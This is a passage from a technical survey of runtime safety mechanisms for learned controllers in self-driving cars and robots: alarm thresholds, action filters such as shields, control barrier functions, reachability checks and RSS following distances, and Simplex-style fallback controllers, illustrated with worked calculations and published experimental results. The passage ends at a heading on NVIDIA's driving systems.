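Averaging recent scores smooths out brief spikes, so SelfOracle averages its reconstruction errors before comparing them with the threshold. However, averaging also delays the alarm. Suppose the normal score is 1, the threshold is 2 and a fault raises the score to 4. At 10 frames a second, an average over 10 frames crosses the threshold after 0.4 s, and an average over 50 frames crosses it after 1.7 s. A car at 30 m/s travels 12 m before the alarm in the first case and 51 m in the second.

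Averaging over a longer window helps most when faults are weak, as with the delivery robot's weakened motor, and helps less when the noise lasts for seconds. Römer and colleagues found that longer windows generally made failure prediction more accurate but slower, and that the best length varied widely between monitors.

### Matching the threshold to the response

The right balance between early warnings and false alarms depends on what the machine does after an alarm. Römer and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot, for which early warnings may justify more false alarms. They contrast it with a warehouse robot, for which a misplaced parcel is rarely dangerous but a person has to check every alarm.

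Bhardwaj and colleagues minimize the false-positive rate plus λ times the average detection time, where a larger λ gives more weight to fast detection. Their average covers only detected failures, so missed failures don't increase the total. A vehicle's designers would have to add a penalty for missed failures.

A simple rule includes that cost. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, B the harm that a response prevents if it is, and C the cost of responding if it is not. Responding is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or

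p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that slowing down slightly does 1 unit of harm if the hazard is not real and prevents 400 units if it is. Stopping on a motorway does 100 units of harm if the hazard is not real, because other cars may hit the stationary vehicle, and prevents 900 units if it is. Slowing down is then justified when the hazard has at least a 0.25% chance of being real, and stopping when it has at least a 10% chance. An alarm with a 0.9% chance of being real justifies slowing down but not stopping.

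If the car can either slow down or stop, stopping is the better choice only when the chance of failure is above about 17%, where the extra harm it prevents outweighs its extra drawbacks. The car could therefore use two thresholds on the same score, a low one for slowing and a high one for stopping. To set them, engineers need to know how often each score precedes a real failure, which they cannot learn from normal runs alone.

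The first response to an alarm can also be another check. *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2021) describes a monitor for cars that follow one another using data sent by radio. At the lowest thresholds, the monitor caught nearly every anomaly, but only 25% to 35% of its alarms were correct. Each alarm starts a plausibility check, so a false alarm mainly wastes computing time, and the designers choose the threshold partly by how much extra checking it causes in normal driving.

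A second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. In the example with 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones, suppose the second check confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 46% of the confirmed alarms are then real, which is enough to justify a stop under the costs above. This assumes that whatever caused a false alarm does not also make the second check more likely to confirm it.

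Han and Qu show that a badly chosen response to alarms can make a filter much less accurate or even unstable. Each alarm made their filter adapt faster and partly reset its uncertainty estimate. During one difficult stretch of uncorrupted weather data, repeated alarms kept this response active, and the error peaked at 12 times that of the same filter without a monitor. With two other forecasting models, the filter became unstable in all six runs. When Han and Qu removed the reset but kept the faster adaptation, none of nine runs became unstable.

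## Checking and correcting unsafe actions

An action filter predicts the result of each action a policy proposes, and blocks or changes the action if the result would break a safety rule. It doesn't need an alarm to trigger it, and it works the same way whatever caused the bad action. For example, an unfamiliar image, a wrong forecast or a badly designed reward can each make a car accelerate towards a parked lorry, and one rule about stopping distance prevents the crash in all three cases. The filter needs a written rule, an estimate of the machine's state and a model of how the machine moves, and it can fail if any of these is wrong.

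### Shields

A filter that checks only whether the next moment is safe acts too late. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute in advance the states from which the system can still obey a given safety rule. They then build a filter, called a shield, that never lets the policy leave those states.

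Shield synthesis treats obeying a safety rule as a game between the system and its surroundings. At each step, the surroundings can do anything the designers' model permits, and then the system picks an action. The algorithm starts with every state that obeys the rule and repeatedly removes those from which the surroundings could force a violation, until there are no more to remove. The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states, whatever happens next.

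One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off up to 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because users could draw off 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen.

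Engineers can place a shield before the policy, where it removes unsafe actions from the list of choices, or after the policy, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A shield placed after the policy can also be added to an already trained policy without retraining it. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a car to drive round a block in a simple simulation. The shield's only information was which side of the car was close to a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing when training ended.

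A policy trained behind such a shield may keep proposing unsafe actions because the shield always corrects them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training. Its guarantee holds only if the surroundings behave as the model permits. Once an observation contradicts the model, the shield allows every action from then on, because the construction counts the game as won.

### Control barrier functions

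Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so a filter for them needs a rule that covers a whole range of commands. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a method that uses a safety margin h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The simplest form of the rule is

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it can approach zero without crossing it. Among the commands u that satisfy the rule, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's command, by minimizing ‖u − u_policy‖².

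Suppose a car is moving at speed v towards a stopped obstacle at distance d. It can brake at 6 m/s² and should stop at least 2 m short. Its margin is the distance that would remain after full braking, less those 2 m:

h = d − 2 − v²/(2·6).

The distance shrinks at rate v, and an acceleration u changes the speed, so dh/dt = −v − vu/6. With α = 1, the rule becomes

u ≤ 6(h/v − 1).

At 15 m/s, it gives these limits:

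| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Limit on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 19.25 m | At most 1.7 m/s² |
| 35.75 m | 15 m | No acceleration |
| 30 m | 9.25 m | Brake at 2.3 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | 4.25 m | Brake at 4.3 m/s² or harder |
| 20.75 m | 0 | Brake at 6 m/s² or harder |

If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter allows it at 40 m. At 25 m, the filter replaces it with braking at 4.3 m/s². If the policy is already braking at 5 m/s² there, the filter changes nothing.

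Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The obvious choice, h = d − 2, does not work directly because its rate of change is −v, which acceleration cannot change instantly. Ames and colleagues describe a general remedy in which engineers pick an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest clearance the machine would have while carrying it out. This gives the formula above for the car. Machines with many moving parts often have no such formula, and finding the clearance and its slope by simulation takes a lot of computation.

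The smallest correction can also leave a robot stuck. If a robot heads straight for a goal behind an obstacle, the filter may cancel its forward motion without steering it around. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show that these filters can create unintended stable resting points.

### Reachability checks

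Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe states from the equations of motion, so engineers do not have to guess a formula for h. For each state, a program works out the best clearance the machine could still keep under the worst disturbance allowed. This clearance is the state's value, and states with a negative value are unsafe. A typical filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged until the machine is about to enter an unsafe state, and then takes the action that keeps the value highest. In the car example, it would do nothing until 20.75 m and then brake at the full 6 m/s², whereas the barrier filter starts braking gently at 35.75 m.

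The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables, and 10⁴⁸ points for the 24 joint angles and speeds of a four-legged robot with twelve joints. Engineers therefore replace the robot with a much simpler model, such as a single body that moves forwards and turns. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) point out that the simplified motion depends on the walking policy, so a filter made for one policy does not readily protect another. The filter is also hard to adapt to new obstacles or terrain. They train a network to estimate the safety values from the robot's recent observations, which makes the filter adaptable but also makes it another learned component that can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

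Planning for the worst case can also make driving less safe. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this in simulated traffic with a hand-written driving policy, comparing a worst-case reachability check with a safeguard that accounts for how well the policy itself avoids collisions.

 The figures cover about 7,200 km for each safeguard, in traffic made more dangerous than normal:

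| Result | Worst-case check | Policy-aware safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 66 | 43 |
| Hard braking | 687 times | 28 times |
| Average speed | 56.2 km/h | 59.3 km/h |

The worst-case check rejected lane changes that might have avoided some of the collisions, because another driver could in theory have made them dangerous.

### A following distance with stated assumptions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, makes reasonable assumptions about what other road users will do instead of assuming the worst. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that no car can rule out every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS instead aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident.

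Its best-known rule is a minimum following distance. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f, in the same direction. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The minimum distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car may need to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

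For two cars at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 39 m. If the gap falls below that, the rear car must brake at b or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. A proof by induction shows that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the same property for motion along the lane.

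Both proofs depend on the assumed values. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 50 m, and a gap of 39 m may end in a crash. Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would raise the minimum to 95 m, which is impractical in ordinary traffic. The Mobileye paper proposes that regulators set the values, with different values for wet or icy roads.

### Checking a whole trajectory

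A planner usually outputs several seconds of motion at once, so a filter can check all of it before the car moves. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, built such a filter for a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving. The filter applies three kinds of check:

- The car must be able to carry out the trajectory, within limits on acceleration, curvature and how abruptly they change.
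- The trajectory must not run a red light or stop sign, violate the right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- It must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users or come too close to them.

If a trajectory fails the checks, the program generates alternatives that follow the lane, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards any that fail the same checks and uses the remaining one closest to the original plan.

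In simulation, the filter cut collisions by 95%:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Learned planner alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The simulator replayed 80 hours of recorded city driving in 25-second scenes. The test was closed-loop for the car, but other road users could only adjust their speed along their recorded paths. Coming within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the road's edge counted as a collision. The planner was poor on its own, with a collision every 11 miles, partly because it cut corners and treated buses as if they were the size of cars. With the filter, the car had a collision every 217 miles, which is a large improvement but doesn't mean the car was ready to drive unsupervised.

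The simulations support the main argument for filters, that they work whatever causes the bad action. With the filter on, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. But the filter also increased passive driving by 29.5%, meaning that the car fell behind the human driver's recorded position while travelling much more slowly.

Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The car followed the filter's alternative trajectories for 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated collision rate, one would expect only 0.7 collisions over 150 miles, so the drive was too short to confirm the result. The paper describes one remaining failure from simulation, in which the planner steered close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The filter did not limit how close the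 car could come to the line, and did not fully allow for errors in predicting what other road users would do.

A trajectory can pass every collision check and still violate the mission's requirements. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Over 108 runs per method, filters that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed between 40% and 48% of its missions. A filter that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised completion to 73%, though it detected only 59% of the faults.

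### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, says its cars use a trajectory check of this kind. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), a separate onboard layer validates the trajectories that its generative driving model produces. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which help with this validation.

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* added that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, unlike SafetyNet's filter, whose rules engineers can read one by one.

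Neither post gives the layer's limits, how often it intervenes, what the car does after a rejection, or how the car performs with the layer switched off. It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to the December post, the driving model generates "signals for trajectory validation" as well as the trajectories. If the layer relies on those signals, one perception error could affect both the plan and the check.

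In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios notes that this argument also favours Waymo over rivals that rely on such systems. Waymo's crash record covers the whole vehicle, so it does not isolate this layer's contribution.

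### Filters on walking and wheeled robots

Experiments on physical robots show the drawbacks of filters more clearly. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) rolled balls at a four-legged robot and a humanoid that detected them with lidar. They compared a predictive filter that plans several steps ahead, a fast barrier filter that corrects only the current velocity, and the two in sequence. The table gives the share of trials, apparently ten per entry, in which the robot avoided every ball.

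| Test | Predictive filter | Fast barrier filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slow ball | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| One fast ball | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Two balls | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Three balls | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The predictive filter failed because it updated too slowly, and the fast filter failed because it did not look ahead and its motion model ignored the robot's speed limits. The filters also disturbed the robot's task to different degrees. The predictive filter made the robot step aside, while the fast one made it back away. With the slow ball, the predictive filter scored 0.127 for efficiency (higher is better), the fast filter 0.065 and the combination 0.105. The combination was therefore slightly less efficient than the predictive filter alone but much more reliable.

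*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy converts desired foot positions into joint movements. Before each step, the filter simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it tries hundreds of alternative foot positions and picks a combination that avoids obstacles while staying close to the original plan.

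In simulated clutter, this filter led to fewer collisions and smaller changes to the plan than barrier and reachability filters. However, the comparison favours it because the other two treated the robot as a single moving body and could not plan where to put each foot. On a real robot, every run succeeded, although an external computer did the calculations.

More computation did not always help. The next table shows one version of the filter with different numbers of search rounds. The table's two counts are in different units, so only their trends can be compared.

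| Search rounds | Computing time | Planning steps with a predicted violation | Time steps in contact with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

Six rounds produced the best plans but the most contact with obstacles, because the robot had already moved by the time each plan was ready. Most of the remaining contacts happened when a leg swung through an obstacle on its way to a safe foothold. Shirwatkar and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they assume the robot knows the position and shape of every obstacle.

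Other researchers use filters to train the policy as well as to guard it. *CBF-RL* (2025) applies a barrier filter during training and rewards a humanoid for actions that respect the barrier, so the finished policy depends less on a filter at runtime. However, a policy that has learned the rule can still break it on unfamiliar inputs. *ORN-CBF* (2025) trains a network to learn the barrier function from observations. In ten runs per method on a small ground robot, success rates ranged from 20% to 100%, and the learned filters did much better than the baselines.

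### When the state estimate or motion model is wrong

The main objection to action filters is that their guarantees depend on how accurately the machine is modelled and its state is estimated. If the car in the worked example is 25 m from the obstacle but its sensors measure 30 m, the filter requires braking at only 2.3 m/s² when it should require 4.3 m/s².

A wrong motion model can be worse. Suppose the policy keeps commanding a steady 15 m/s and the filter assumes that the brakes can deliver 6 m/s². On a wet road, where they deliver at most 4 m/s², the car stops about 0.2 m from the obstacle instead of 2 m. It avoids a collision only because it braked gently at the start. On snow, where the brakes deliver at most 3 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, even though the filter has followed its rule at every step.

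Ames and colleagues point out that if noise pushes the machine out of the safe set, the barrier rule brings it back. But this works only if the machine can brake, steer or otherwise act as strongly as the rule requires. At 15 m/s and h = −1, the rule requires braking at 6.4 m/s², which is more than the car can do.

Robust versions of the filter add a reserve. If errors can reduce dh/dt by at most w, the rule becomes

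dh/dt + αh ≥ w.

With w = 3 m/s in the example, the car may accelerate by at most 0.5 m/s² at 40 m, instead of 1.7 m/s², and must start braking 3 m earlier. A larger reserve covers larger errors but interferes more with normal driving. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) is an early analysis of how barrier functions behave when the motion model is wrong. Yamaguchi and colleagues use a reserve that is larger where h changes steeply with position, because a small tracking error does more harm there.

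In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a four-legged robot had to cross a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp without sliding out of a safe zone. It consistently failed with no filter and with an ordinary barrier filter that assumed no disturbance, but it succeeded in four of five runs with a barrier filter that allowed for random disturbances. An external camera system tracked the robot's position, so the test covered errors in the motion model but not in the robot's own sensing.

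*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that a robust filter kept a simulated humanoid's feet apart despite an inaccurate model, whereas without a filter the feet overlapped by more than 3 cm. The comparison did not include an ordinary barrier filter, so it doesn't show whether the robust term was necessary.

Engineers also need to know how large the robot's tracking errors can be. The proof by Yamaguchi and colleagues assumes that the robot follows velocity commands accurately enough, but when a learned walking policy executes those commands, engineers may have no bound on the error. The paper suggests starting with cautious settings and adjusting them until the robot performs adequately, so engineers have to establish safety by testing.

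A reserve of this kind does not cover an obstacle that is missing from the map. When Yamaguchi and colleagues rolled a ball through a scene, a map made directly from each lidar scan marked only 11% of the occupied cells, and a standard method that accumulates evidence over time marked 25%. Their own method, which also fills gaps between neighbouring points, marked 98%. With either of the first two maps, the same barrier filter would have protected the robot from a much smaller share of the obstacles around it.

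## Switching to a fallback controller

An action filter corrects individual commands but leaves the policy in control. The Simplex architecture instead switches control from the policy to a second controller, which can carry out a whole manoeuvre that engineers have designed and tested in advance. The machine loses the policy's skill while the second controller drives, so designers have to decide when to switch and when to switch back.

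### The three parts and their origin

When a Simplex system is used with a learned policy, the policy is the advanced controller and runs the machine most of the time. The fallback, called the baseline controller, is simple enough for engineers to prove that it will keep the machine safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of states. These states are its recoverable region. A decision module checks the machine's state and switches to the fallback before the policy can take the machine out of that region.

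The Simplex architecture comes from Lui Sha and colleagues, who presented it at the 1998 American Control Conference as a way to upgrade control systems while they run. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its first purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, with a trusted controller taking over if the new one misbehaved. Engineers can use the same arrangement for a neural network that nobody can verify.

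Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the original Simplex architecture, an advanced controller that produced an unsafe command stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. This suits a laboratory test, but a delivery robot would finish most of its trips on the fallback controller.

### Working out when to switch

The simplest fallback brakes as hard as it can. Its recoverable region contains every state in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than the braking distance, v²/(2b) for speed v and braking b. The decision module acts only once per control period T, and during that period the policy might accelerate at up to a. The fallback must therefore take over as soon as the gap is smaller than

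vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s might have a control period of 0.1 s, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s². In one period it can travel 2.0 m and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 34.3 m to stop. The fallback therefore has to take control once the gap to the obstacle is below about 36.4 m. If the policy stayed in control at 36.0 m and accelerated for one period, the car would have 34.0 m left and would hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s, even with the fallback braking fully from then on.

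This rule assumes the worst command the policy could give. Phan and colleagues also describe a less cautious rule, in which the module simulates the command the policy proposed. If the policy is already braking at 2 m/s², the car needs only 34.7 m, so the policy can keep control longer. When the motion is uncertain, the module can compute every state the car might reach in one period and switch if any lies outside the region.

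### One period of warning on a real robot

The calculation is exact only if the machine moves as the model predicts. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a wheeled robot that delivers parcels along pavements and must stay within 1 m of its path. They made the controller fail by reversing its steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety proof, looking one period (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path.

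On the physical robot, the same rule failed badly. The table adds up the results for three circular paths and three choices of fallback:

| How far ahead the module looked | Handovers to the fallback | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof applies only if the robot is still inside the recoverable region when the fallback controller takes over. With too short a horizon, the robot had probably left that region by then, so the proof did not guarantee that the fallback would bring it back.

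All three violations at 0.5 s involved a version with two fallbacks, a slow one that can recover from larger errors and a faster one that shortens the recovery. In each case, the module had switched directly to the faster fallback. In the ideal simulation, having both fallbacks had let the faulty controller drive slightly farther from the path before a handover, with no apparent drawback.

Jäger and colleagues then set the horizon to 0.6 s and handed the steering to a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving the robot. In three runs on an urban test track, the fallback took over about once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. These counts exclude handovers triggered by discontinuities at the start and end of each run. The decision took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms control period. However, they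 chose the horizon through simulation and trials on the robot, and a different surface or load might require another one.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

A fallback controller is hard to prove safe if it does anything more complicated than brake in a straight line. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives a safety proof for a fallback that handles lane changes. Its system, Simplex-Drive, pairs a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a fallback based on velocity obstacles, a method that rules out any velocity that would lead to a collision if the other vehicles kept their current velocities. The paper also verifies the module that switches between the two. It reports that in simulated dense traffic the system stayed safe without losing performance, even when the policy drifted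 towards danger.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) describes a design that does not require a proof that the fallback is safe. In each period, the policy proposes one command, and a backup planner adds a sequence of commands that should end somewhere safe. For a car, this could mean steering to the side of the road and stopping. The decision module simulates the policy's command followed by the backup commands. If the combined sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the policy's command. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the module discards it and continues with the sequence it stored before.

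Suppose the car from the earlier example is 40 m from an obstacle and a faulty policy keeps accelerating at 3 m/s². The backup plan is always to brake fully after the policy's command:

| Period | Speed | Gap | Distance the new plan needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 36.4 m | Accept, and accelerate |
| 2 | 20.3 m/s | 38.0 m | 37.4 m | Accept, and accelerate |
| 3 | 20.6 m/s | 35.9 m | 38.5 m | Reject, and brake as planned in period 2 |

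The car stops about 0.6 m from the obstacle. It would stop at the same place even if the backup planner had crashed in period 3, because the stored plan was already complete.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two untrusted programs output, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only plans that are safe forever. A module that rejected every plan would also meet this guarantee, so they prove a second property, called transparency. It means that the policy keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available and the planner and module always find it. In one simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft crossed a circle, controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided without the checks, but all of them kept 1,500 feet apart when the checks were used.

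The proof now depends on the motion model and the check instead of the fallback, and both must be correct in every period. The drone planner that waits for a language model's answer also relies on always having a feasible escape route.

### Reachable sets on a small racing car

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built a reachability check for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their program computes a chain of boxes that contains every position the car could reach over a short horizon under the current command. It does the same for other cars, assuming they keep their speed and direction. If the car's boxes overlap an obstacle, a wall or another car's boxes, a fallback controller takes over. It steers towards the widest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if anything comes within 0.5 m.

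The program is fast enough for a small onboard computer. With a budget of 10 ms, it took about 5 ms on average and missed its deadline in at most 1.6% of cycles.

Musau and colleagues tested three main controllers in simulation, at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, with and without obstacles. Each controller drove 60 one-minute runs alone and 60 with the fallback available.

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, alone | Runs with a collision, with the fallback |
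|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 | 0 |
| Camera network trained to imitate the path follower | 41 | 12 |
| Gap follower | 6 | 10 |

The fallback helped the path follower and the network a great deal, but it made the gap follower worse. All ten of the gap follower's collisions with the fallback came at 0.5 m/s with the fewest cars on the track, a setting where it had not crashed without the fallback. The paper does not explain these collisions. The other cars also drove at 0.5 m/s, so a car that kept slowing to 0.3 m/s or stopping may have been in their way. Musau and colleagues say that they did not verify their fallback and assumed it was safe.

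Collisions were also more frequent at higher speeds. With the fallback available, the camera network had a collision in 1 of 20 runs at 0.5 m/s, 4 of 20 at 1.0 m/s and 7 of 20 at 1.5 m/s. The fallback has to start from the speed and heading produced by the policy. In the worked example, raising the speed from 20 to 30 m/s increases the switching distance from 36 to 80 m, and 80 m may be farther than the sensors can reliably detect a small obstacle.

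### When the fallback does most of the driving

Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions by looking much farther ahead, but the fallback controller then drove much more of the time. Even before that change, the check passed only 13% to 25% of the gap follower's commands at 1.0 m/s and above, so much of the improvement at those speeds may come from driving slowly.

Uncertainty has the same effect, because the boxes must grow to cover everything that might happen. When the car knew its position exactly, the learned main controller drove 80% of the time with no uncertainty in the motion model's parameters and 45% of the time with 30% uncertainty. When the car had to estimate its position from its sensors, those shares fell to 77% and 42%, and with 45% parameter uncertainty the main controller drove less than 2% of the time.

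Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, reduce needless handovers by using two tests. A fast formula, proved correct in advance, tests whether the car can still reach its next waypoint at the right speed, and a reachability check tests whether it could hit something soon. If only the waypoint test fails, the neural network keeps control, since there is no immediate danger and the car may get back on course by itself. If the reachability check fails, a predictive controller steers towards a recent state that passed both tests. They report that a simulated racing car followed its track safely under this scheme. Leaving the neural network in control is sensible where missing a waypoint does little harm, but the reachability check offers no assurance beyond its short time horizon.

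### Giving control back

If a module returns control to the policy as soon as the switching rule permits, it may have to take control away again immediately. Such rapid switching wears out actuators and can make the motion unstable. Phan and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition for returning control. At their simulated rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five control periods at top speed, and it rules out another handover for at least the next four periods.

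Neural Simplex also retrains the policy while the fallback drives. The policy keeps proposing commands, a simulator works out where each would have led, and commands that would have triggered the fallback get a large penalty. In 1,000 test runs without a fallback, these were the results before and after about 71,000 updates:

| Outcome | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Command that would trigger the fallback | 100 | 8 |
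| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than retraining, presumably because retraining concentrates on the situations in which the policy fails. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the test is weak evidence of performance in new surroundings. The safety argument still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the policy.

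Another experiment by Phan and colleagues supports the earlier concern about policies trained behind a shield. They trained policies to balance a pendulum, replacing each unsafe command with a safe one and letting the policies learn only from the replacement. These policies then issued unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs, while policies that were instead penalized for their own unsafe commands issued none.

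A car that resumes normal driving after a fixed distance may still face the rain or sensor fault that caused the handover. In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) use different methods for leaving the learned policy and returning to it. To decide whether to leave, the switching module uses a small trained network to estimate each controller's speed and chance of collision, then immediately picks the one with the better weighted score. To decide whether to return, it uses a planner that simulates many possible continuations of the trip, with changes in weather, traffic and road, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of switches. The planner can run for longer because the fallback is driving in the meantime. The paper reports fewer collisions and better performance than existing methods in the CARLA simulator. But the decision to leave the policy depends on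 another learned component, and it comes with no proof of safety unless engineers add a verified rule.

Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, address a robot that switches back and forth without ever arriving. They give each state a score V that falls to zero at the goal. Their module detects a bad action only after it has happened, by which time V may have risen by up to Δ. The fallback must then lower V by at least δ, a larger amount, before the policy can resume. Each round trip therefore gains at least δ − Δ, and the number of recoveries cannot exceed

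1 + V_max/(δ − Δ).

If V is at most 100, Δ is 2 and δ is 5, there can be no more than 34 recoveries.

In 20 simulated runs, the robot reached the goal every time with this rule and 18 times without it. The rule also cut the number of times the policy regained control from 796 to 320. However, the policy alone and the fallback alone also reached the goal in all 20 runs, which weakens the comparison. The team then tried the system on a 6,000 kg robot on asphalt and soft ground. In 24 trials, the fallback took control eight times, and the policy later regained control each time. The team did not verify the proof's conditions for that robot.

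### A fallback that relies on the same camera

Every switching rule described so far relies on the positions of obstacles. If the perception network misses a parked lorry, the decision module will not switch in response to it, and a fallback that uses the same object list will not brake for it. Many cheaper designs have this problem, but Perception Simplex avoids it with its separate lidar algorithm.

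In *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots* (2019), Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues paired a steering network with a supervisor on DeepNNCar, a radio-controlled car with one front camera. The supervisor finds lane lines by conventional image processing and can only steer straight ahead or 30° to either side. It identified the track segment correctly in 89.6% of 3,000 images. It was safer than the network in bends but worse on straights, so neither could serve as a trusted fallback everywhere.

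They therefore blended the two steering angles instead of switching:

s = w_L s_L + w_S s_S,

where s_L is the network's angle and s_S the supervisor's. In the simple version, the network steers alone while the two roughly agree. When they disagree by more than a set amount, the car slows and uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so that angles of 10° and 30° become 14°. A second version uses reinforcement learning to choose the weights and the speed, giving the supervisor more influence in bends.

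The simple version left the track 40% less often than the network alone, and the second version 60% less often, while driving at about 0.4 m/s. These are useful gains for a car that cost about $418, but Ramakrishna and colleagues tuned both versions on the same track where they measured the result. Blending also raised the time per steering decision from 80 to 130 ms. It doesn't guarantee safety, because the average of two safe plans can be unsafe, as in the example of the robot reaching around a cup.

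The supervisor is also vulnerable to conditions that could affect the network. Bright light reflecting off the track made lane detection fail, so the team controlled the lighting during tests. Both programs depend on the same camera, so glare could mislead them into agreeing, which would make the car speed up.

### NVIDIA's two driving systems

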